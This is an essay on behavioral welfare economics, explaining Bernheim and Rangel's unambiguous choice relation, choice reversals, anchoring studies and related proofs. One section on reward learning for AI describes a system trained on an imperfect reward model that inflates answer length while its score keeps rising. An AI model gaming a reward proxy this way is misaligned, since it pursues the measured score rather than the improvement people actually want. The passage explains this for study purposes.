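# Welfare analysis from inconsistent choices without assuming true preferences

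## Why inconsistent choices are a problem for judging welfare

Welfare economics studies whether a change, such as a new tax or a different default in a pension plan, leaves people better or worse off. Its main evidence is what people choose. This evidence is hard to use when choices conflict, as they often do. A person may choose an option x over an option y in one setting and y over x in another, though neither option has changed. In 2009 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a way to judge welfare from such choices without assuming that they reflect a hidden true preference. On their criterion, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person's choices between x and y conflict, the criterion does not rank them.

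### From choice to welfare

Economists call the inference from "she would choose x" to "she is better off with x" revealed preference. Bernheim (2016) identifies its premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgments, and those preferences guide our choices. Suppose a policy will lead a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. If these premises hold, whether the change is good for her depends on whether she would choose the salad, a factual question that an economist can investigate without having an opinion about which meal is better.

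Economists mostly see purchases and prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* describes how they infer a ranking from these. They treat the amount a shopper spends as her budget and use the prices to work out which other baskets of goods she could have afforded. They then count the basket she chose as at least as good as each of those.

Inferring welfare from choices works only if the choices are consistent. The basic test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that a person who chooses x from a set containing y never chooses y over x from another set containing both. Suppose a diner picks fish from a menu of fish, pasta and soup, then switches to pasta when the waiter tells her the soup has run out. Fish and pasta were available both times, so she has violated the axiom. An economist who infers her welfare from her choices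 has to conclude that she is better off with fish than with pasta and also better off with pasta than with fish.

The weak axiom guarantees a ranking without circles only when economists know what a person would choose from every set of up to three options. For example, a diner might take fish over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over fish. These choices are circular, but they satisfy the weak axiom because each pair came up only once. If the waiter offers her all three together, whatever she takes will clash with one of her earlier choices. Economists rarely know what a person would choose from all these sets, and when they don't, they have to assume the strong axiom, which directly rules out circular chains of any length.

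### Choice reversals

The diner's menu changed, but in a choice reversal the options stay the same and the choice changes because of some feature of the setting. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the working-paper version of their 2009 article, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use this term instead of the more common "preference reversal" because it is more precise.

The order of a list can change what people choose. Each Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research emails more than 23,000 subscribers a list of its new papers in effectively random order. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First* (2017), found that the paper at the top got 33% more views and, later, 27% more citations than it would have elsewhere on the list.

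An arbitrary number can also influence a choice, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a random device might hold them to either answer. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

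A person's choice can also depend on when she makes it. In Bernheim and Rangel's illustration, two options pay off at the same moment, and the person picks y if she decides in advance but x if she decides when the moment comes. For example, someone might order fruit for tomorrow's lunch, then take the cake when tomorrow comes. Lim (2019) counts present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, among the anomalies found in simple choice experiments.

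Neither the study of lists nor the study of anchors observed one person choosing both ways. But luck decided which students in the anchoring study had high social security numbers, so the two groups should have had the same tastes on average. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* therefore concludes that one person could value the same item at $10 or at $30, depending on which numbers she happened to see beforehand.

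Researchers disagree about how strong anchoring is. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes the abstract of a re-examination by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found very weak effects for common market goods. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is…* (2020) reports no effect from a random anchor. The research blog Data Colada defends the 2003 results, arguing that selective reporting is unlikely to explain them and pointing to successful repetitions in the classroom. The most reasonable reading seems to be that the effect is real but smaller than the first experiments suggested. Choice reversals do not depend on anchoring, though the stronger claim that people have no settled valuations to begin with depends on it somewhat more.

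### Correcting choices towards a true preference

Economists have responded to inconsistent choices in three broad ways. Many keep the idea of a true preference, a stable ranking of options that exists in a person's mind before and apart from any choice. On this view, a reversal shows that something, such as haste or a misleading display, kept the person from choosing according to that ranking, and the analyst's job is to model the interference and remove its effect. This approach is hard to fault when the interference is obvious, as when a shopper misreads a label and her choice doesn't reveal what she wants.

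In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) argues that once analysts allow unusual explanations of behaviour, too many of them fit. He considers a man who splits a prize fairly with a partner, when he could keep it all, to avoid guilt. The man might be happiest if somebody else forced the whole prize on him. Asking him whether he would like that does not help, because saying yes would make him responsible for the unfair outcome and bring back the guilt.

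Bernheim gives this a mathematical form. Let f(x) be what the person gets out of option x itself, and let g(x) be how virtuous x is. His well-being is

well-being = f(x) − α × [g(most virtuous option on offer) − g(x)]

where the bracket stands for guilt and α, a large number, for how much guilt hurts. Some invented figures show the difficulty. Say f is 5 for the fair split and 10 for keeping everything, g is 1 and 0 respectively, and α is 100. Given the choice, he splits the prize, for a well-being of 5, since keeping it would bring him 10 − 100 = −90. If keeping everything is the only option on offer, there is no guilt and he gets 10. Now change f for keeping everything from 10 to 2. He still splits the prize whenever he has the choice, yet forcing all of it on him would now leave him worse off than the fair split. Two opposite facts about his well-being produce identical choices, and no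 further observation of what he chooses can separate them.

His choices in this example are consistent, so the difficulty can arise without choice reversals. Analysts normally avoid this difficulty by assuming that well-being depends only on what a person ends up with. That assumption is much harder to defend for someone whose choices depend on the setting.

A more basic doubt is whether the true ranking exists. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a ranking that a person forms only when asked to choose or judge. Ariely and colleagues connect their results to this research, citing a 1995 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in turn included the paper by Ariely and colleagues in their collection *The Construction of Preference*. The anchoring experiments suggest how people might construct preferences. Suppose a student has only a vague sense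 that an average bottle of wine is worth somewhere between $5 and $30. Asked whether she would pay $25, she has no definite value to consult, and for whatever reason she says yes. She then treats that answer as a precedent. If an average bottle is worth $25 to her, a rare one must be worth more, so she gives later answers that are consistent with the first.

On this account, a person who remembered all her past choices and avoided contradicting them could fully satisfy the axioms of revealed preference, even if her first choice was close to arbitrary. Orderly behaviour therefore may not reveal a true preference.

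Ignorance of the goods does not adequately explain inconsistent choices either. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues had 132 participants listen to an unpleasant 30-second tone before naming their price for hearing it again, so everyone knew what they were pricing. Participants who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents demanded about 40.

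People's valuations are still not entirely arbitrary. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a trackball, whatever their social security number. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe two opposite views, that preferences already exist and that people construct them, and place most researchers somewhere in between. But correcting a choice for error requires a standard of correctness, and if a person had no ranking until someone asked her, an analyst who claims to recover one has supplied part of it.

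### Measuring happiness, or staying with choice

Other economists would put less weight on choices and ask people how happy or satisfied they are. Survey answers are as observable as purchases, and they seem to come closer to what people feel. Bernheim, who favours a choice-based approach, raises several objections in his 2016 paper. One is that what people mean by "happy" can leave out things that matter to them and that their choices take into account. For example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine, but she takes a soda because she has to drive home.

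Another objection is that people may change how they use the happiness scale. People who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. Bernheim suspects that they have come to treat their new condition as normal and re-centred the scale on it. If so, a researcher cannot tell from the ratings alone whether people's well-being has changed or only their use of the scale. In pilot surveys he ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, though such ratings were common for past happiness.

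Bernheim would still use such surveys as evidence of what people would choose where nobody can observe a well-informed choice. But relying on surveys instead of choices would not solve the original problem, because people's reports of their happiness are inconsistent too.

Bernheim and Rangel developed the remaining response, which is discussed below. They define welfare by the choices themselves, without looking for a ranking behind them. The analyst uses the choices that deserve to count, draws conclusions where they agree, and accepts that some questions have no answer. If the most a person will pay for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the seller presents it, then owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, and her choices don't determine a more exact figure.

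Defining welfare by what a person would choose does not solve the puzzle of the guilty man, because it sets aside the happiness he might get from a forced windfall. Some readers will find that evasive. There is also a practical risk that a criterion that gives no ranking when choices conflict could leave most options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel are relying on behaviour being coherent enough to prevent this.

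### Rewards learned from choices

Engineers who train AI systems also work from human choices, in a practice known as reward learning: fitting a numerical objective for the system to data on what people choose or how they rate things. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, outlines the standard procedure for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, a function that scores outputs in place of a human judge. Finally they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. When the data are choices between pairs of responses, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response x a score r(x) and sets

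P(x chosen over y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In this basic form, a response has the same score in every setting, so if people choose x in some comparisons and y in others, the formula can represent that only as chance variation around a fixed ranking.

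Lambert calls the resulting reward at best a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what they actually want, and he warns of over-optimization. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a proxy stops tracking its target when someone optimizes it hard. A reward model that slightly overrates long answers does little harm if it only scores ordinary ones. But a system trained to maximize that score will produce longer and longer answers, and its score will keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

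This version of Goodhart's law needs a target that exists independently of the proxy. In reward learning, the natural candidate is what people truly prefer. But if people construct at least some of their preferences when they choose, there may be no such target for those choices, and it is then unclear what a proxy fails to capture.

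## Separating the options from the conditions of choice

To recognize a choice reversal, an analyst has to decide which features of a situation belong to the options and which to the setting. Two analysts who decide this differently may disagree about whether the same behaviour was inconsistent.

### Generalized choice situations

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalized choice situation, G = (X, d), which consists of a constraint set, X, and an ancillary condition, d. The constraint set contains the options a person can choose from, given the information objectively available to her. The ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect her choice but that the evaluator does not count as part of the options.

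The choice correspondence, C(X, d), is the set of options in X that she is willing to choose when d holds. It always contains at least one option, and it contains more than one if she is willing to choose any of several. In this notation, a choice reversal occurs when C(X, d′) differs from C(X, d″).

Suppose a student in the anchoring experiment can either buy the keyboard for $30 or go without it. X contains these two options, and d is the number she considered beforehand. If she would go without it after considering $12 but buy it after considering $88, then C(X, 12) = {go without} and C(X, 88) = {buy}.

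Other ancillary conditions include the order of a list, a label marking one option as the status quo, the prominence of a default, and the time of the choice. The position of two AI responses on a rater's screen would be another. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, cite several studies in which the weather at the moment of choosing affected decisions that had no immediate consequences. Which ancillary conditions the analyst includes depends on the theory of behaviour being used. Standard consumer theory has none, while theories of present bias need one for the timing of decisions.

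Hunger also affects what people choose, but Bernheim and Rangel treat it as a welfare-relevant state rather than an ancillary condition. A welfare-relevant state is a circumstance that changes how good an outcome is for the person. They mention passing moods as another possible example. An option can be a plan that depends on such states, such as "a sandwich if I am hungry and a salad if I am not".

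In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) imagines a man called Norman who orders lunch for a meeting a week away. His order may depend on whether he places it at 1 pm, just after eating, or at 4 pm, when he is hungry. His hunger next week will affect how much he enjoys the meal, but his hunger while ordering will not. It is therefore natural to treat the food as the option and the time of ordering as the ancillary condition, as Bernheim does.

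### Why there has to be a line

Norman's behaviour can also be read as consistent. Perhaps he cares about what he orders and when he orders it, as well as what he eats. In that case "a salad ordered at 1 pm" and "a salad ordered at 4 pm" are different options.

An analyst could treat any feature of a situation as part of the option in the same way. But as Bernheim and Rangel point out, if every feature is part of the option, each option is available in only one situation. No two choices could then conflict, and no choice could be used as a guide in a different situation. If Norman ordered salad at 1 pm on a wet Tuesday from a menu with salad at the top, that would be no evidence about what he should have on Wednesday.

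An analyst can also put too little into the options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, give the example of a matchmaker who picks a man from a group for a particular woman. The matchmaker's pick changes with the woman, but this is not inconsistent, because matching a man to one woman is a different outcome from matching him to another. The woman is therefore part of the option.

### The delegation test

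Bernheim and Rangel suggest sorting features by asking what happens to them when a planner decides on the person's behalf. Features that concern only the person's experience of the outcome stay the same whoever decides. Colour, for example, can be part of the option. A planner who has to give someone either a red car or a green car can sensibly ask which she would choose, because red means the same thing whichever of them chooses.

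Other features concern the act of choosing, and these change when the planner chooses instead. Take the person who orders fruit a day ahead but picks cake at lunchtime, and call these two moments t − 1 and t. An analyst could remove the conflict by including the time of choice in the options, which would become "cake chosen by her at t", "cake chosen by her at t − 1" and so on. But if a planner decides for her, the options become "cake chosen by the planner at t" and "fruit chosen by the planner at t". She has never faced these options, so neither of her choices gives the planner any guidance.

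If the analyst describes an option only as "cake chosen at t", without saying who chooses, a planner who follows a person's choices would serve that person cake if he decides at lunchtime and fruit if he decides the day before. Bernheim and Rangel say that no existing work on time inconsistency adopts this standard. The time of choosing matters because it affects the person who chooses, and a planner choosing for someone else does not feel that person's temptation.

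They conclude that the options are just cake and fruit, that the time of choice is an ancillary condition, and that her choices give the planner conflicting guidance. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it before temptation could interfere. Others would trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance. Her choices don't show which view is right, so both choices count unless the analyst has grounds to exclude one from the welfare-relevant domain.

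Asking her when she would rather choose doesn't settle it either, because in Bernheim and Rangel's notation, a choice between two generalized choice situations is itself a third situation. It contains all the options from both, and its ancillary condition describes the new procedure. Bernheim adds that if two settings out of three lead to the same choice, the third is not necessarily flawed.

The delegation test identifies what a planner can learn from a person's choices, but it does not establish that she is indifferent to everything else. Bernheim's later paper explicitly assumes that people care about the conditions of choice only because those conditions affect what they end up with. He makes this assumption because, if Norman cares about placing the order himself, a planner cannot infer from his orders which lunch is better for him when someone else places the order.

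### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein independently developed a similar notation. They write a decision as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of alternatives and f is a frame, which is observable information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives. The person's choice is written c(A, f).

Their paper works through several kinds of frame, including defaults, lists, deadlines and limits on how many alternatives a person can consider. In the default example, the person gives every alternative a value u, and the default also gets a bonus β. She keeps the default x if

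u(x) + β(x) ≥ u(a) for every other alternative a

and otherwise takes the alternative with the highest u. To use invented numbers, say u is 5 for one pension plan and 6 for another, and β is 2. If the first plan is the default she keeps it, because 7 is more than 6. If the second is the default she keeps that one instead.

Bernheim and Rangel wanted a way to judge welfare, whereas Salant and Rubinstein mainly wanted to know when choices affected by frames look like those of someone maximizing a stable ranking. Salant and Rubinstein have reservations about treating such a ranking as a measure of well-being, because they consider choice and well-being independent in principle and think equating them requires a strong assumption.

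Salant and Rubinstein also separate options from conditions differently than Bernheim and Rangel do. Applying Salant and Rubinstein's definition requires a view about what a rational person would consider relevant, while the delegation test only requires checking whether a feature changes when somebody else decides. The difference can matter for moods. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person picks the alternative at the top of her ranking when she is in a good mood and the one at the bottom when she is in a bad mood. They treat the mood as a frame, while Bernheim and Rangel allow for moods that change how good an outcome is for her.

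Salant and Rubinstein give a good reason for recording frames. Suppose a shopper multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it and buys the product with the highest result. Enough advertising can lead her to buy any of the products. An observer who records only which products she sometimes buys will learn nothing about what she values, but one who also counts the advertisements can infer a good deal. A criterion that requires her choices to agree under every advertising campaign would not rank any of the products.

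### Hard cases

Defaults are a standard example of an ancillary condition, but a default can also convey advice. Suppose an employer enrols new staff in one of two pension plans unless they ask for the other. Some people keep the default because switching is a nuisance. Others reason that the employer has compared the plans and picked the better one for people like them. If the employer has done so, the default gives them information about the plans. Bernheim and Rangel define the constraint set X by the information objectively available, so an informative default changes X itself. Someone whose choice follows the default has therefore not necessarily reversed her choice. If the employer picked the default by tossing a coin and told everyone, the default would be purely ancillary.

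The same difficulty arises in shops. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) studies recommendations, endorsements and "best-seller" banners, which shoppers may interpret as relevant to their own preferences. In its model, a product x is worth u(x) to the shopper, and displaying it in one of these ways adds a non-negative amount v(x). The model fits equally well whether the banner taught her something about the product or merely made it more appealing, so her purchases alone do not show whether the banner should count as part of the option or as a condition of choice. The analyst would also need to know what she took the banner to mean.

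Two descriptions can give the same information in different words, as in Cheung and Masatlioglu's example of food labelled "25% fat" or "75% lean". If the label affects only what a shopper buys, it is an ancillary condition. But she might also enjoy the meal more because she thinks of it as lean. The delegation test is fairly clear in this case. If a planner could serve her the same food with the same label, and she would enjoy it just as much as if she had picked it herself, the label is part of her experience and can count as part of the option.

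Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, assume that buyers encounter frames only at the point of sale, and argue that the extra appeal frames create is likely to be temporary. That seems right for a slogan on a shelf, but less obviously so for a label that sits in the fridge all week.

Timing can also be part of an experience. A person who holds a lottery ticket may enjoy or dread the suspense whether or not she picked the ticket herself. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the option to include the date she learns the result, but not the date she chooses.

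Pleasure in having chosen is harder to deal with, as are guilt and pride about a choice. These feelings are real experiences, but they depend on who made the decision. Suppose Norman is on a diet, and it irritates him to turn down pasta. What he gets is then a pair, the menu and the meal. When he takes salad from a menu of pasta and salad, he shows that he prefers

({pasta, salad}, salad) to ({pasta, salad}, pasta).

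A planner who orders for Norman can give him either ({salad}, salad) or ({pasta}, pasta), and Norman's choice is no evidence about which of these is better for him. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the non-comparability problem. If a utility function U(X, x) explains all of his choices, then so does U(X, x) + W(X), for any function W. W(X) is the same for every item on menu X, so it doesn't affect what he chooses from that menu, but it may determine whether he is better off with one menu or another.

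Bernheim and colleagues prove that letting people choose between menus does not, in general, separate the options from the conditions of choice, because choosing a menu can itself bring guilt or pride. This holds however many stages of choice the analyst observes. The analyst can separate the two only by assuming that these feelings stop mattering at some stage, and that assumption cannot be tested by observing choices. Autonomy is especially difficult to separate out because choosing to have none would itself be an exercise of autonomy.

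They also tested whether the problem matters in practice. In an online experiment, participants divided a few dollars with a partner. For example, they could choose between $2 for themselves with 50 cents for the partner and $4 for themselves with nothing for the partner. At other times a computer imposed one of these divisions. Participants rated their guilt, pride, happiness and four other reactions to each division. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much weight participants gave to each reaction, then applied the same weights to the divisions the computer had imposed.

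Participants were better off with a given division when the computer imposed it without revealing the alternative than when they chose it themselves. The gap was larger for unequal divisions. An analyst who relied on choices alone would therefore overstate how much participants gained from an equal division over an unequal one, and might even misjudge which was better for them. The stakes were small, and the method assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Still, the result is direct evidence that who chooses an outcome can affect how good it is.

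### What the choice of line leaves open

Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will separate the options from the conditions of choice in different ways. They reply that the method works with any such separation, and that it shows analysts who reach different conclusions why they disagree. In the lunch example, one analyst might treat the time of choosing as ancillary and find that the person's choices do not rank cake and fruit. Another might treat it as part of the options and find no inconsistency. The advantage of the method is that both can see they agree about everything she would choose and disagree only about whether the time of choosing is part of what she gets.

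But they cannot use the method to decide who is right. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that an analyst can explain almost any behaviour either as an effect of framing or as the result of unusual tastes, so analysts need evidence other than choices to justify where they draw the line. Bernheim suggests looking at how a condition affects people, since one that demonstrably confuses them belongs to the setting. He would also ask people what they care about, which he considers safer than asking how much they care. Both suggestions are sensible, but they mean that an approach designed to avoid claims about what is in people's minds needs some such claims before an analyst can list the options. Bernheim concedes that this is true of any choice-based method.

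The reply is weakest when the disputed feature never changes what the person chooses, as with the guilty man. If the analyst treats his guilt about choosing as ancillary, the method ranks the fair split above keeping everything, and she finds no conflict in his choices to make her doubt that ranking. If she makes the guilt part of the options, she can no longer use his choices to rank the outcomes a planner could impose on him.

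## The unambiguous choice relation and what can be proved about it

After separating the options from the conditions of choice, an analyst needs a rule for turning choices into judgments about welfare. Bernheim and Rangel look for a relation that compares any two options, because a policy may replace one option with another when the person would have chosen neither. They consider a simpler rule too limited. That rule counts an option as good for a person if she would choose it from the available set under some condition, so it cannot show whether such a replacement is an improvement.

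### The definitions

The relation uses only choices from the welfare-relevant domain, the choice situations whose choices the analyst accepts as evidence of welfare. Which situations belong there is a separate question, and the results below take the domain as given. The unambiguous choice relation, P*, is then

x P* y if, for every situation (X, d) in the domain with x and y both in X, y is not in C(X, d).

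The relation x P* y means that the person never chooses y when x is available, so a single exception rules it out. If someone chooses tea over coffee on a thousand mornings and coffee over tea on one, and all these choices count, P* does not rank tea above coffee.

In Bernheim's example with four fruits, Norma always chooses an apple when she can have one, and never chooses an orange when she can have another fruit. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the setting. An analyst can conclude that replacing her orange with any of the other fruits makes her better off, but can't tell whether replacing her pear with a banana makes her better or worse off.

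Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker relation, R′:

x R′ y if, for every situation (X, d) in the domain with x and y both in X, y is in C(X, d) only if x is too.

If x R′ y, the person may be willing to choose y when x is available, but only if she is also willing to choose x. If she always chooses exactly one option, x R′ y means the same as x P* y for any two different options x and y.

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) illustrates the difference with a traveller who picks Amsterdam over Brussels. She would accept either option when choosing between Brussels and Korea, or between Amsterdam and Korea. Offered all three, she would accept Amsterdam or Korea but not Brussels. The only ranking P* gives is Amsterdam above Brussels. It does not rank Korea above Brussels, because she is willing to choose Brussels when Korea is the alternative.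 But whenever both are available and she is willing to choose Brussels, she is also willing to choose Korea, so Korea R′ Brussels. The reverse fails because she would accept Korea but not Brussels when offered all three.

The same example shows that "unranked" does not mean "equally good". P* does not rank Korea against Amsterdam or Brussels. If that meant Korea was as good as each of them, Amsterdam and Brussels would be equally good too, but P* ranks one above the other.

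Bernheim and Rangel make two assumptions:

1. Every non-empty finite set of options occurs in the domain under at least one ancillary condition.
2. In every situation in the domain, the person is willing to choose at least one of the options.

Without the first assumption, P* could contradict itself. If x and y were never available together, she would trivially never choose either one when the other was available, so P* would rank each above the other. Both assumptions allow her choices to be circular, to depend on the weather, or to change when someone adds an option she doesn't want. When her choices satisfy the standard axioms and don't depend on the ancillary conditions, P* is the same as ordinary strict revealed preference.

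### Why P* has no cycles

A criterion that ranked x above y, y above z and z above x would be useless to a planner, who could keep "improving" a person's situation and end up back at the start. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never cycles like this, however erratic the choices. Suppose it did, so that x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to xₙ, with xₙ P* x₁.

1. By the first assumption, the domain contains a situation in which the options are exactly x₁ to xₙ.
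2. The person does not choose x₂ in that situation, because x₁ is available and x₁ P* x₂. She does not choose x₃, because x₂ is available, and so on up to xₙ.
3. She does not choose x₁ either, because xₙ is available.
4. She is therefore unwilling to choose anything, which contradicts the second assumption.

This result is a corollary of their Theorem 1, which also covers R′. Under the theorem, if each option in a chain stands in the relation R′ to the next and at least one link is also a P* link, then the last option cannot stand in the relation R′ to the first. The proof is nearly the same. Number the options so that the P* link comes first, and suppose the chain closes into a circle. When the person can choose from all of them, she does not choose x₂, because x₁ is available. She does not choose x₃ either, because if she were willing to choose it, she would also have to be willing to choose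 x₂. The argument continues around the circle until it rules out x₁, and again there is no option left for her to choose.

Bernheim and Rangel conclude that a planner who takes R′ to mean "no worse than" and P* to mean "better than" cannot become a money pump. A money pump is someone whom others can lead through a series of trades, each of which she accepts, until she is back where she started but poorer.

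The absence of cycles is also enough to guarantee that every finite set has a best option, in the sense that P* ranks no other option in the set above it. Bernheim and Rangel call such an option a weak welfare optimum. To find one, an analyst can start with any option in the set and switch to another whenever P* ranks it above the current one. Without cycles, the search never returns to an option it has left, so in a finite set it must stop at an option with none ranked above it.

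A set may have several weak welfare optima, and P* need not rank them against one another. Economists normally impose the stronger requirement that a ranking cover every pair and be transitive, meaning that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. Bernheim points out that no condition weaker than the absence of cycles would guarantee an optimum in every finite set. The options in a cycle form a finite set with no optimum, because each has another above it.

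### The diner's circular choices

Bernheim and Rangel's first example has the same pattern as the diner's circular choices. She chooses fish over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over fish, and she takes fish when offered all three. There are no ancillary conditions. To determine whether P* ranks one dish above another, an analyst has to look at every menu that includes both.

| Pair | Choice when only these two are on offer | Choice from all three | P* |
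|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and pasta | Fish | Fish | Fish above pasta |
| Pasta and soup | Pasta | Fish | Pasta above soup |
| Fish and soup | Soup | Fish | Unranked |

P* is not transitive here. It ranks fish above pasta and pasta above soup, but not fish above soup, because she chose soup when she could have had fish. Every menu still has a best option. Among the three dishes, fish is the only weak welfare optimum, since pasta and soup are each ranked below another dish.

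Now suppose the analyst knows only what she chooses from pairs. The domain no longer includes the menu with all three dishes, so the first assumption fails. In these pairs she never chooses fish when soup is available, so P* now ranks soup above fish. This creates a cycle, and a planner who has to pick one of the three dishes for her will find another ranked above each. Bernheim and Rangel note that this problem disappears once the analyst learns what she would choose from the full menu, either by observing her or by extrapolating from a reliable model of her behaviour.

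More generally, removing situations from the domain can add rankings but never remove them, because fewer situations mean fewer possible exceptions. An analyst who has seen only a small part of someone's behaviour will therefore tend to find more rankings than the full record would support. In the diner's case, the additional ranking creates the cycle.

This also limits how freely an analyst can discard suspect choices. Bernheim suggests that if the order of a list affects choices among three or more options but not choices between two, the analyst can restrict the domain to pairs. That would remove the distorted choices, but it would also remove every larger set, and the guarantee against cycles depends on those sets. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge this problem when they discuss giving priority to simple two-option choices. They reply that these choices are coherent anyway in some settings,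 which the analyst would have to check case by case.

They contrast P* with a relation that Salant and Rubinstein proposed separately, which ranks x above y if the person picks x from {x, y} under every frame. That relation depends only on choices between two options, so it ranks the diner's dishes in a circle even when the analyst knows which dish she picks when all three are offered.

A small change to the example shows why Bernheim and Rangel use P*, rather than the strict part of R′, to identify improvements. The strict part of R′ ranks x above y when x R′ y but not y R′ x. Suppose the diner's choices from pairs are as before, but she is willing to choose any of the three dishes when all are on offer. Whenever fish and pasta are both available and she is willing to choose pasta, she is also willing to choose fish, and from the pair she chooses only fish. The strict part of R′ therefore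 ranks fish above pasta. By the same reasoning, it ranks pasta above soup and soup above fish, which creates a cycle. P* ranks none of the dishes above another, because she is willing to choose any of them when all three are on offer.

None of this depends on why the diner chose as she did. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) calls the approach "model-free", in contrast to approaches that assume a particular explanation of behaviour, for example that the diner did not notice every dish.

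### Never overruling a choice

A welfare criterion overrules a choice if it implies that the person would have been better off with another available option. P* never overrules a choice in the domain. If a person chooses y from a set X in a situation in the domain, no other option x in X can rank above y, because x P* y would mean that she never chooses y when x is available. Everything she chooses from X is therefore a weak welfare optimum in X.

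An analyst who uses P* therefore cannot justify an intervention by claiming that it improves on a choice in the domain. But the analyst can still recommend an intervention that improves on a choice outside the domain, such as a choice based on a misunderstanding. The analyst can also recommend correcting market failures such as pollution, as in standard economics.

This property is easy to satisfy on its own, since a relation that ranks nothing never overrules a choice. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 2 shows that P* is the most discerning relation with the property, meaning that P* includes every ranking found in any other such relation.

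To prove this, let Q be any relation that never overrules a choice, and suppose that Q ranks x above y but P* does not. Then there must be some situation in the domain in which x is available and the person chooses y. Q implies that she would have been better off with x, so it overrules her choice, which contradicts the assumption. Every ranking in Q is therefore also in P*, so any option that is optimal under P* is also optimal under Q.

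For the diner, fish and soup are the only pair that P* leaves unranked. Ranking fish above soup would overrule her choice of soup from the two-dish menu, and ranking soup above fish would overrule her choice of fish from the full menu.

Anyone who wants a complete ranking has to overrule some choices. Horan and Sprumont (2015), in *Welfare criteria from choice*, accept this. They call P* "fairly innocuous" but regret that it is incomplete for anyone who isn't fully rational. Their solution ranks first whatever the person chooses from all the options, ranks second whatever she chooses from those that remain, and so on. For the diner, this gives fish first, pasta second and soup third, which overrules her choice of soup over fish.

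Horan and Sprumont prove that, if the person picks exactly one option from each set, theirs is the only way to complete P* that satisfies two conditions, neutrality and persistence. Neutrality requires that the names of the options make no difference. Persistence requires that if two people's choices lead to the same ranking, and a third person's choice from every set matches the choice of at least one of them, then her choices lead to that ranking too. Horan and Sprumont claim that persistence is natural and keeps the problem manageable, but not that it is morally compelling. These are fairly weak reasons for concluding that the diner is better off with fish than with soup.

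### Options that are optimal but never chosen

Under P*, an option can also be optimal in a set from which the person never chooses it. The diner always takes soup from the menu of fish and soup, but fish is still a weak welfare optimum on that menu because she takes fish over soup when pasta is also available. In general, an option x is a weak welfare optimum in a set X if, for each other option y in X, the person chooses x with y available in some situation in the domain, even if that situation involves a different set from X.

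Bernheim and Rangel defend this apparent defect with an example loosely based on an experiment by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. A man can take a jam or nothing. He takes strawberry when it is offered with any one other flavour, but takes nothing when thirty flavours, including strawberry, are on offer.

An analyst could say that taking nothing is the best option in the large set, since that is what the consumer chooses from it, or that strawberry is best, since the consumer takes it over every alternative when the decision is simple enough not to overwhelm him. His choices are compatible with both views, so P* does not rank strawberry and taking nothing against each other, and both are weak welfare optima in the large set. P* can still rule out the other 29 flavours, because it ranks strawberry above them all as long as he never takes one of them when strawberry is available.

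Bernheim and Rangel also considered the opposite requirement, that an option can be optimal in a set only if the person chooses it from that set under some condition. They object that this would dismiss the case for strawberry. Another problem is that for many patterns of choice, including the diner's, no relation can meet the requirement. She chooses one dish from each pair, so the relation would have to rank that dish above the other. It would then rank fish above pasta, pasta above soup and soup above fish, leaving no optimal dish on the full menu.

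### Three properties that single out P*

In his 2016 paper, Bernheim argues for P* differently, by setting out three properties that any sensible welfare relation W should have.

1. Coherence: W has no cycles.
2. Respect for unambiguous choice: if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation in the domain, then W ranks x above y.
3. Consistency with the domain: if the person chooses x from X in some situation in the domain, then W ranks nothing else in X above x.

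He still assumes that every set of options occurs in the domain at least once, and proves that P* is the only relation with all three properties.

The second property guarantees that W includes every ranking in P*. The third is the requirement never to overrule a choice, so by the argument for Theorem 2, W cannot include any ranking that is not in P*. W and P* are therefore identical. The proof doesn't need the first property, coherence, which follows from the other two because P* has no cycles. Anyone who rejects P* therefore has to reject the second or third property.

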